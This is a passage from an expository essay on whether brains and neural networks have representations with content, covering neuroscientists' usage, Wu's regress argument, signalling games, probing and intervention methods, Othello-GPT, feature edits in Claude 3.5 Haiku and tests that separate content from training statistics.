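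Favela and Machery expected scientists to accept that a brain area can misrepresent something, but the scientists mostly didn't. Favela and Machery therefore suggest that the scientists' concept of representation may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. If so, many claims about what a brain area represents would be only about natural information.

The details of the survey limit this conclusion somewhat. A participant could reasonably regard a single response to a house as noise. The version with the larger network showed only that the area affects other areas and didn't mention any history of selection or learning, so the result is little evidence of whether scientists would accept a theory like Millikan's or Shea's.

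Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, objects that scientists use concepts for more than sorting things into kinds. Researchers model traffic with fluid mechanics, but asking them whether traffic is a fluid would not reveal how they use the concept of a fluid. Richmond adds that scientists may answer cautiously if they know the questions come from philosophers, who tend to be particular about definitions.

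The neuroscientist John Krakauer was more impatient in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, a discussion that Paul Middlebrooks hosted in 2025. Krakauer thinks a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations exist, because injury and disease can selectively destroy the abilities that depend on them. In his view, neuroscientists borrowed the word for something entirely different, correlations between neurons and stimuli. Rosa Cao, a philosopher and former neuroscientist, was willing to let them keep the word, and said that "the only bad part is equivocating between the two".

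In a *Precis* of the survey, Favela and Machery doubt that philosophers can reform the word "representation", since scientists take little notice of their definitions, and they think it too widespread to eliminate easily. They now take seriously the idea that its vagueness is useful. "Gene" is similarly imprecise, and this may help molecular and behavioural biologists to talk to each other. Favela said in the discussion that he would still rather get rid of "representation". Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, favour tolerating the ambiguity for a different reason. They argue that nobody can remove it yet because scientists don't yet know how to achieve the goal for which they use the concept. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls this tolerance "a sad fate" for so important a concept. Others are still trying to make the vocabulary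 more precise. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a core set of dimensions for describing representations.

A survey about a word can't establish whether any brain state has content. A vague word may well help people in different fields start a conversation, but a researcher has to specify which notion they mean, and collect the evidence it requires, to decide whether the person in prism glasses reaches to the wrong side because a state misrepresents the cup.

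### The hard problem of content

A deeper worry is that nobody can explain how a physical system comes to have content. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin call this the hard problem of content. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) describes it as the problem of specifying the nature and origins of semantic content.

Natural scientists can appeal to covariation, but covariation alone cannot be true or false. A theorist can get from covariation to content by assuming that something in the system already takes a state to be about the world, but this assumes what the theory was meant to explain. According to Ramstead and colleagues, critics of representation believe that every attempt so far has made this mistake. Hutto and Myin, who are enactivists, conclude that basic cognition has no content at all and explain it as an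 organism's skilled engagement with its surroundings.

Wu argues that the difficulty is general. Five leading approaches to the mind all start, when someone asks them for the origin of content, from a system that already has it:

- The language of thought hypothesis explains thinking as computation over mental symbols, and so begins with symbols that already have content. Fodor, its best-known defender, argued that a person who learns a concept by testing hypotheses must already have the concept to frame the right hypothesis.
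- Teleosemantics begins with mechanisms that natural selection has preserved because of how later parts of the organism use their states.
- Predictive processing explains perception as the correction of predictions from an internal model of the causes of sensory input. The model needs initial probabilities, or priors. If these are only mathematical quantities, they don't explain content. If they are expectations about the world, they already have it.
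- Enactivism avoids the problem for basic cognition, but if thinking about absent or abstract things requires content, enactivists still have to explain how organisms began to do it.
- Edmund Husserl's phenomenology traces how particular contents form within a consciousness that is already directed at things.

Wu thinks this produces a regress. Suppose a theory explains how a system acquired a representation R, but only by assuming that the system already had a representational organisation R*. The theorist then has to explain R*, and on Wu's argument must assume a further organisation R** to do so. Calling R* innate moves the question to the evolution of the species, where it arises again.

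Every theory leaves something unexplained, and Wu doesn't object to that. Geneticists could explain inheritance by means of genes before anyone knew what genes were made of. Wu's complaint is that the five approaches are more like someone who invokes genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared. Wu doesn't claim that the origin of content is inexplicable, only that existing theories keep putting off the explanation. A theory that escapes the regress must meet two conditions:

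- Non-Presupposition. None of the concepts that do the explaining may presuppose that the system had content-manipulable representations before the transition.
- Transition Intelligibility. Using only such concepts, the theory must make the transition understandable and not arbitrary.

### Does downstream use presuppose content?

The regress requires every explanation in the existing vocabulary to fail, so a single successful one would stop it. Teleosemantics is the natural candidate, because Wu agrees that natural selection itself presupposes no content. But on a teleosemantic theory, a state counts as a representation only if some downstream part of the organism uses it. Wu infers that the states selection works on already belong to an organisation "that uses them as guiding representations", and objects that teleosemantics cannot explain how this organisation began.

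The theory doesn't need the words "as guiding representations". Selection requires only a state that affects behaviour, and behaviour that affects survival. A mutation might happen to connect a light-sensitive cell in a small sea creature to a muscle, so that the creature swims downwards in bright light. In the first creature to have it, this connection is only causal. If more predators hunt in bright water, creatures with the connection will leave more offspring, and their descendants will have it because of what it does. The cell's activity acquires a function only at this point, and with it, on the teleosemantic view, a content, but its downstream use already existed as plain cause and effect.

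Wu's treatment of Dretske has the same weakness. Wu objects that when an animal learns to respond to an indicator, the learning presupposes "the relevant causal-functional architecture". In Shea's peanut example, that architecture consists of a state that occurs when the light is on, a reaching movement, and a reward that can strengthen the link between the state and the movement. All of these need an explanation, but none has to have content. By Wu's own definitions, Dretske's theory therefore depends on something it doesn't explain, but this presupposition isn't vicious.

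### Meaning from coloured balls

Signalling games allow a stricter test because every part of the starting state can be inspected. David Lewis introduced them in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meanings without prior verbal agreement. Skyrms later studied versions in which the players learn by simple reinforcement.

Suppose each day is rainy or dry with equal probability. A sender detects the weather and turns on a red or a blue light. A receiver detects only the light and either takes an umbrella or leaves it behind. Both get a reward if the receiver takes the umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it behind on a dry one.

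Neither player needs to understand anything, since each "choice" is a random draw from an urn. The sender has one urn for rainy days and one for dry days, each with a red ball and a blue ball. The receiver has one urn for red lights and one for blue lights, each with a "take" ball and a "leave" ball. Each drawn ball goes back into its urn, along with another of the same kind if the round was a success.

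At first the light carries no information about the weather, and the players succeed half the time. Say the first day is rainy, the light is red and the receiver takes the umbrella. The sender's rain urn now has two red balls and one blue, and the receiver's red urn has two "take" balls and one "leave". On the next rainy day, the chance of success is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 0.61.

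On a dry day the chance of success drops to 5/12, or about 0.42, because the sender is still as likely to show red as blue and the receiver now tends to take the umbrella on red. The average over rainy and dry days is about 0.51. The gain is tiny, but each success makes similar successes more likely. Skyrms and three co-authors proved in 2009 that the players in this game reach perfect signalling with probability 1 when the two states are equally likely. Early luck determines whether red comes to signal rain or dry weather. In larger games, or with unequal probabilities, the players can get stuck with imperfect signals.

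If the players have learned to use red for rain, a red light on a dry day is a mistake by the standards of teleosemantics. It makes the receiver carry an umbrella for nothing, and the receiver responds to red this way because red went with rain in the past. The receiver used the light from the first day, since its colour determined which urn the ball came from, but the light had no content then. The sender and receiver could also be two parts of one brain. A description of the starting state needs only balls, draws and rewards, and a simple rule produces each later state from the one before. This appears to satisfy both of Wu's conditions.

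Wu would reply that a physical description of the urns doesn't explain why the red light counts as a representation, and that explaining this requires representational concepts. But the Non-Presupposition condition forbids only assuming that content was there beforehand. Someone who explains how water freezes can call the result ice without assuming that the water was already frozen.

Someone who denies that the red light ever acquires content is harder to answer. Hutto and Myin could say that the players' responses have become well coordinated, but that nothing in the game is true or false. Whether they would be right depends on whether teleosemantics is right about what content is, which the game can't settle. This long-standing disagreement is serious, but it gives no reason to think that every explanation of content's origin must be circular. The game also produces only simple signals.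 If content-manipulable representation required inference and the combining of concepts, as Wu's introduction suggests, the players would still be far from it.

### Networks that evolved a memory

Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami studied a richer case in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*. Their measure of representation, which holds the sensor readings fixed, is

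R = I(E; M | S),

where E stands for the environment, M for the agent's internal states and S for its sensors. If large and small blocks produce the same sensor reading equally often, an internal state that reliably records the size of the block contributes 1 bit.

The agents were at the bottom of a simulated 20-by-20 grid. Blocks fell diagonally, and an agent had to catch those two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide. It had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor readings were ambiguous. To succeed, it had to compare readings from at least two moments, which requires memory.

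Marstaller and colleagues started with random networks of 16 units and let them evolve for 10,000 generations. They scored each network on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction, and higher-scoring networks left more copies, with random mutations. They did 200 runs with ordinary artificial neurons and 200 with units that work as logic gates. The logic networks reached a perfect score in 18 runs, while the best neural network got 77 out of 80.

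As R rose in the logic networks, the latest sensor reading predicted the next movement less well, which suggests that internal states had taken over some of the control. Marstaller and colleagues found that these states shared more information with the environment two steps earlier than with the current environment, as one would expect of a memory.

Selection depends only on which blocks the agent catches and avoids, not on what its internal states are about. The random networks at the start had units and connections but no history of success. On Shea's theory, the evolved networks have a task function because selection stabilised catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. If a unit that normally records a large block fails to do so, and the agent catches the block as a result, the unit has misrepresented the block's size. This transition, like the one in the signalling game, seems to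 need no content at the start.

However, R can't establish that content on its own. Like any measure of covariation, it doesn't distinguish correct representation from error, and a state can raise R without affecting the agent's movements. The experimenters also chose which features of the environment to count: whether any sensor was active, and the block's side, size and direction.

R also does not always correlate with performance. The correlation was 0.55 among the final logic networks, but it was not significant among the neural networks (−0.10). In an earlier experiment with neural networks whose wiring could not evolve, performance improved while R stayed roughly constant. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that memories are harder to form with artificial neurons of this kind than with logic gates.

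## Is the information that can be decoded from a state used?

A unit in one of Marstaller's evolved agents could carry information about the falling blocks without affecting the agent's movements. The same can happen in much larger networks, where researchers usually start with a probe.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

To build a probe, researchers run many inputs through a trained network and save the activation that one layer produces for each. They label every input with a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the saved activations, without changing the network. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. The researchers then test the probe on activations from new inputs.

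Success on new inputs means that the activations carry information about the property. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode the right label using the probe's probabilities, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

where h is the activation. If half the sentences are in the past tense, for example, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an L of 0.3 bits then guarantees at least 0.7 bits of mutual information. Failure is less informative, because a different probe might have succeeded.

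Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that how to interpret a probe's score, such as 87.8, depends on what it is compared with. One useful comparison is a network of the same design with random weights. Probes often do well on these networks too, because even a random mixture of the input preserves a good deal of information about it. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can often label. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated tests rated the features from random transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network learned.

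A probe can also score well by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label that a probe can learn only by memorising it. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the control task, while a simpler one scores 95 and 70. The simpler probe's success is better evidence about the network, because its selectivity is 25 points rather than 7. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones.

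### Properties the task did not need

A selective probe can still find information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on a version of the data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same amount of ordinary data.

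A probe recovered tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy from one type of network trained on the past-tense data, and with 82.9 per cent accuracy from the same type trained on the ordinary data. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Results were similar for probes that tested whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network on the full ordinary data but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

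Ravichander and colleagues also tested networks on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. This suggests that irrelevant information tends to persist unless a network has too little capacity for it. Finding a property with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network needs that property, and they think a failure to find one can be more meaningful.

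### How usable information can grow

By the data processing inequality, later layers can't have more mutual information with a property than the input has, but they can still be more useful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use a measure that takes account of how hard the information is to extract. It depends on a chosen family V of decoders, such as all linear probes:

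H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](Y) that any decoder f in V can achieve

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here R is the activation, Y is the property, and f[R](Y) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct value of Y. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y when the decoder receives no activation. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

An example from a board game shows how usable information can grow. Suppose a layer records the colour of a disc as c and the player to move as t, each +1 for black and −1 for white, with all four combinations equally likely. The disc belongs to the player to move when c and t match. A linear probe can't detect whether they match, because any weights that raise the score for (+1, +1) lower it equally for (−1, −1). The best it can do is give each answer a probability of ½, so the usable information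 is zero.

Now suppose the next layer multiplies the two numbers and keeps m = c × t together with t. A linear probe can read the owner from m. But the colour is now m × t, so a linear probe can no longer read it.

| Property of the disc | Usable by a linear probe when the layer has c and t | Usable by a linear probe when the layer has m and t | Mutual information in either layer |
|---|---|---|---|
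| Belongs to the player whose turn it is | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is black | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Either layer's numbers determine the other's, so the mutual information stays the same. The multiplication has only changed which property is easy to read.

Comparisons between layers should also account for the information already in the word vectors. A layer might discard each word's usual part of speech but keep the unusual cases that depend on context. Simply comparing a probe on the layer with a probe on the word vectors would then make the layer appear to have less information. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by comparing a probe given only the word vector with one given both the word vector and the layer's activation. In ELMo, an early language model, two successive layers appeared to add 0.20 and 0.16 bits about parts of speech under the simple comparison. The new method gave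 0.22 and 0.20, so the later layer had lost less than it seemed.

Choosing V means guessing what the rest of the network can do with an activation. The guess may be good, and Baker and colleagues note that linear decoding is the standard choice in neuroscience too. But the network may not use information even when its format is convenient, and the only way to find out is to change the information and see whether the network's output changes.

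### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns ideas from philosophy into tests for networks. On this account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property.

Harding's hypothetical example is BERT, a language model from 2018, after further training to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it is treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could test this in three steps:

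1. Information. The researcher trains probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations at some layer. If they succeed on new sentences, the activations carry the information.
2. Use. The researcher takes sentences that BERT classifies correctly and changes the activations until the probes become less certain about the part of speech. Harding calls this an ablate intervention. If BERT uses the information, it should now make more mistakes on sentences where the part of speech matters.
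3. Misrepresentation. The researcher returns to the sentence about waltzes and changes the activation so that the probes move towards "noun". If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence's being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

Harding calls the change in the last step a "correct" intervention because it moves the probes' outputs towards the true label. The more general "modify" intervention can move them towards any label the researcher chooses.

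All these interventions must leave other information intact. If the change also disrupted the information about which word is the subject, BERT might do worse because of that disruption. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same results before and after the intervention. The researcher should also use several probes for the target property, since nobody knows exactly how later layers read it.

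The change in output must also fit the property that was removed. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent as the next word after "the man with the children". Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should bring these probabilities closer together. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent, only the tense would have changed, which would not be evidence that the model had been using the information about number.

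Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. Yetman leaves it out, and Harding assesses it relative to a task the researcher specifies. The test for use doesn't depend on that dispute.

### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, comes close to an ablate intervention. They train a linear probe to decode a property, then remove from every activation the part that the probe uses. They repeat this with new probes on what is left until no linear probe can decode the property. Then they let the network finish its computation and measure how much worse it performs. In BERT, a property's importance for predicting words was not correlated with how accurately a probe could decode it.

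Removing directions from an activation does some damage to the network whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

Harding points out that the procedure can remove too little or too much. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so later layers might do so as well. The procedure can also alter other properties. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the probe for tense uses only the first number. Erasing tense leaves (0, 4). If another property's value is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, it falls from 5 to 3.2, even though the procedure was meant to erase only tense.

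### Stimulating the brain

Neuroscientists used interventions to separate information from use long before anyone did so in language models. Pohl and colleagues organise the evidence for a neural representation along four dimensions. For a feature s and a neural response r, two of them are

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r).

Suppose a field of dots moves left or right equally often, and a group of neurons has four equally common states, two of which occur only with leftward motion and two only with rightward motion. The group's sensitivity to direction is 1, because the direction can always be decoded from its state. Its specificity is ½, because half of its variation is unrelated to direction. The other two dimensions are invariance and functionality. A response to direction is invariant to brightness if, for a given direction, it doesn't change with brightness.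 It is functional if the rest of the brain uses it, and establishing that usually takes an intervention.

There is strong evidence of this kind for the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond preferentially to particular directions of motion. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome electrically stimulated monkeys' MT neurons that preferred one direction, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Damage to MT impairs monkeys' perception of motion specifically, and magnetic suppression of the corresponding area does the same in people.

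In Harding's terms, the damage resembles an ablate intervention and the stimulation resembles a modify intervention. The stimulation is better evidence about content, because damage could impair motion perception just by cutting off a necessary input. It is hard to explain why stimulating "upward" neurons should produce reports of upward motion unless later areas use those neurons' activity as a sign of upward motion.

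Recordings can also help show whether information is used if perception changes while the stimulus stays the same. A flat image of a rotating transparent cylinder can appear to turn either way, and the apparent direction switches spontaneously. MT activity predicts which direction a monkey will report. Since the image doesn't change, this correlation can't arise only because the neurons and the reports both depend on the image. But MT activity might still just reflect a decision made elsewhere, which is why Pohl and colleagues give special weight to direct interventions.

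The case of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the human brain, is less clear. It responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes two challenges to the idea that it specialises in faces. First, the area also responds when bird-watchers look at birds and car experts look at cars, so it might serve expert recognition in general. Second, researchers can tell from its activity whether someone is looking at a cat, a chair or a pair of scissors.

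In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in this region in a patient with electrodes implanted there. The faces of real people in the room looked severely distorted to him, and the effect was specific to faces. This is good evidence that the region contributes to seeing faces. However, people are experts at faces, so both accounts predict the distortion. Stimulating the region in a bird-watcher who is looking at a bird would be a better test. Researchers can also decode information about chairs and scissors that the brain may not use, and stimulation during face perception can't settle whether it does.

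### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind on a neural network uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours along several lines, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

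Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves, each written as a list of moves such as "C5". They did not give it the rules or show it a board, and it started with no information about how the 60 possible moves were related. When the trained network was given part of a new game, its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with under 7 per cent before training.

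The network could not have achieved this result by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its predictions for the excluded games were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of tiles at the best layer, compared with 26.2 per cent in a network with random weights. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent.

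They edited this information to find out whether the network used it. They chose a tile and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe decoded a different colour for that tile. They did this at several layers in succession, because later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. Then they had the network predict the next move. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

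Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board. With the edit, they averaged 0.12. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because it includes an illegal move and misses a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move for every 17 boards.

The edits worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have arisen in the training data, so the network cannot have learned which moves tend to follow them. It must be combining information about separate tiles according to something like the rules. Li and colleagues also changed the encoded state of each tile in turn and measured the effect on the network's top predicted move. The tiles with the largest effect were nearly always the ones that made that move legal.

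### What the reanalyses found

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the non-linear probes might have computed the board themselves. The edits make this less likely, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the doubt. Its linear probes, trained to label each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, were correct for up to 99.6 per cent of tiles. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached only about 75 per cent.

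The example of c, t and m explains the difference. If the network records who owns a disc and whose turn it is, recovering the disc's colour requires a multiplication that a linear probe can't do. The figure of 75 per cent is also consistent with this, because about half the tiles are empty on average, and a probe that found every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about three-quarters of the time.

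Nanda and colleagues found a much simpler way to edit the board. To change a tile's owner, they added a multiple of one fixed vector to the activation at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

From about the middle of a game onwards, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. This complicates the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises as a procedure in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. When the board is nearly full, most empty tiles are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use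 the board throughout, but not always as its only method.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to people who share a sheet of scratch paper. Several layers gradually fill in the board while others are already reading it. This would explain why editing a single layer had some effect but editing several worked better.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that these studies do not explain why the board appears in the network. Shai and colleagues' work on belief states suggests part of the answer. Two games that reach the same board with the same player to move allow the same continuations, while a difference in the board usually affects which moves are legal later. Tracking the board therefore helps a network predict moves, but this doesn't explain how training finds a way to compute it.

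Othello-GPT meets the requirement for use better than any other case described so far. Researchers can decode the board, alter one tile and predict how the list of legal moves will change. But the network is tiny, and its training data had only one kind of structure to learn.

### Editing large language models

Similar edits sometimes work in large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal features associated with Texas that were active as the model computed the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated ones associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to a modify intervention, because the edit replaced Texas with California and left the request for a capital in place.

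In Ma and Rui's study of rhyming couplets, probes could often decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break in all three of the largest models, but only Gemma made much use of it there. A researcher who used only probes would have explained all three models in the same way.

Harding identifies a weakness in replacing one activation with another, as Ma and Rui did. The new activation comes from a different text, so it also carries every other difference between the two texts. The swap also shows how the model behaves in the state that the other text produced, and that state might itself misrepresent the property. For example, if a model confused nouns with verbs in both sentences, swapping the activations would not reveal the confusion. This weakness matters less for the couplets, where the swap made the model switch to the particular rhyme of the other couplet.

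A newer approach translates activations directly into text. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an activation in words and are trained so that another network can rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours this kind of work. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its models in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

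Translating an activation into text is still decoding, and the translator is a far more flexible decoder than a linear probe. If the translator writes that a model is planning to rhyme with "fright", it may have inferred the plan from information about the first line, as a non-linear probe might compute a board. Even an accurate description doesn't show that the model uses what is described. Researchers could test this by rewriting the description, turning it back into an activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

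### When interventions mislead

An edit can push a network into a state that no input would produce. Later layers may then behave strangely, and Harding warns that the effect can grow from layer to layer. In that case, a change in the output would reveal little about how the network normally works. Researchers can guard against this by making the smallest edit that changes the probe's answer and comparing it with random edits of the same size. If random edits produce the same errors, the property the probe detects isn't responsible for them.

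Networks can also undo an edit. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the layer after the edited one restored the disc's original colour, and the edit lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. So if an edit has no effect, the network may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two give the same output. If the outputs agree across many such changes, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

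*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be perfectly aligned with any network by some mapping. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would do and choose a new activation that leads to the right output, even if the network itself doesn't run the algorithm.

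This problem also arises in practice. The paper reports nearly perfect agreement in networks with random weights, including on the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who received something. The mappings also worked on new data, so testing for generalization would not have exposed the problem. The paper suggests restricting the mapping to linear functions if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh how well a mapping works against how complicated it is.

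This objection applies much less to the edits Nanda and colleagues made to Othello-GPT. Each edit adds a multiple of a fixed vector for a single tile, whatever the rest of the board looks like. Such an edit can't compute which moves the change makes legal, so the network must compute that.

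## Do internal states follow content when content and statistics part?

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with California ones, the model named Sacramento as the capital. A state that stood for California would have this effect, but so could one that only made associated words more likely, because "California" and "Sacramento" often occur together in text. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which the facts and the usual associations support different answers.

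### Wu's expectation

Wu proposes a test along these lines. We would expect a system with content-manipulable representations to keep following content even where the statistics of its training data favor a different prediction. In the story about the country where July is the coldest month, for example, it should predict sledges in July rather than beaches.

Wu calls this an expectation and not a necessary condition, and the weaker claim is right because a state with content is only one of the causes of behaviour. A commuter whose office has moved may walk to the old building out of habit, but that doesn't show that nothing in their brain stands for the new address. The test also may not apply to simple creatures, because it concerns operations such as inference. A frog's state might stand for food even though the frog can't reason about food.

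Passing the test isn't proof of representation either. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. She could get there by using a mental map, but also by trying every road, or by taking every right turn and getting lucky. She could also have a good map and fail to arrive because of roadworks. Yetman concludes that no behaviour shows by itself whether someone is using a representation.

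### Logic tests from 2023 and 2024

The studies that Wu cites are now mainly of historical interest. *LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and other models on basic rules of logic, and they failed 29 to 90 per cent of the cases. Wu takes these failures to show that the models followed the statistics of their training text. The failure rates don't establish this, because a model can get logic wrong for other reasons.

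In *Conceptual and Unbiased Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the associations directly by having GPT-4 replace the specific nouns in a question with general types. "Is Miami on the American West Coast?" became "Is City X on Coast Y?". The model under test saw only the general question and wrote a short program to answer it, which the researchers then ran with the original nouns. Scores were 9 to 28 per cent lower than when the models reasoned through the original questions.

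The drop is hard to interpret because the models not only lost the familiar nouns but also had to write a program that would work for any nouns. One program about animals and their colours went wrong because it overlooked animals that change colour for camouflage. A model that knows which animal the question is about might remember that it changes colour, which would be relevant knowledge rather than a misleading association.

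One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is better evidence for Wu's reading. They asked GPT-3.5 a question that combined a sport with prime numbers. With those words visible, the model kept giving the wrong answer, apparently because it associated prime numbers too strongly with mathematics to connect them with the sport's rules and scoring. When they hid the words, it wrote a program that gave the right answer.

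### Rotated colours and compass points

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, designed a cleaner test. They gave GPT-3 colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen mixes. These covered the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. They then asked GPT-3 to name colours from other regions.

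Tables of colour codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have remembered the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space. Every name moved to a new code, but names that had been close together stayed close together. Anything GPT-3 remembered about the real codes would favour the wrong names. In another version, they assigned the names to codes at random.

They did the same with compass directions, using grids of zeros with a single 1. Normally a 1 at the top is "north". In a rotated version, the top might be "east" and the right-hand side "south", so the bottom should be "west", although it is usually "south". The table gives the percentage of questions where GPT-3's top three answers included the right one, when it had seen examples from only one part of the space.

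| | Ordinary | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34 | 36 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 60 | 61 | 9 |

Rotation barely changed the scores, while random assignment made them much worse. The 13 per cent that Yetman treats as chance is GPT-3's own score in the random version. Picking colour names blindly would score close to zero. Patel and Pavlick also accepted partial answers, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red", which probably raised all three colour scores. The largest GPT-2 model, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 21, 20 and 14 per cent on the directions, so it benefited much less from a consistent arrangement.

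GPT-3 could therefore use the relations among the names instead of memorised pairs. It presumably learned those relations, such as north being opposite south, from text too. The test separates memorised pairs from learned relations, but it doesn't show that either connects to anything beyond text.

### Look-up tables, exact and approximate

Yetman argues from this result, and from Othello-GPT's legal moves after an opening that was not in its training data, that language models do not always work as look-up tables. An exact table can return only the answers stored in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 13, and a table of the real colour codes would give the wrong names after a rotation.

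Some critics have suggested that language models are approximate look-up tables, which can handle new inputs by matching them to similar old ones. Yetman's example is a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. The new word "kitty" shares three of its four letter pairs (ki, it and tt) with "kitten", so the program correctly answers *chaton*.

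Yetman replies that such a program already has representations, since it compares new words with stored features of old ones. That is true on Yetman's own account, which allows a state to represent a feature of text, but it is less helpful for Wu's question. The program would translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because "kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and en) and none with "cat". It generalises to new words, but it fails when a new word is spelled like a stored one and has a different meaning.

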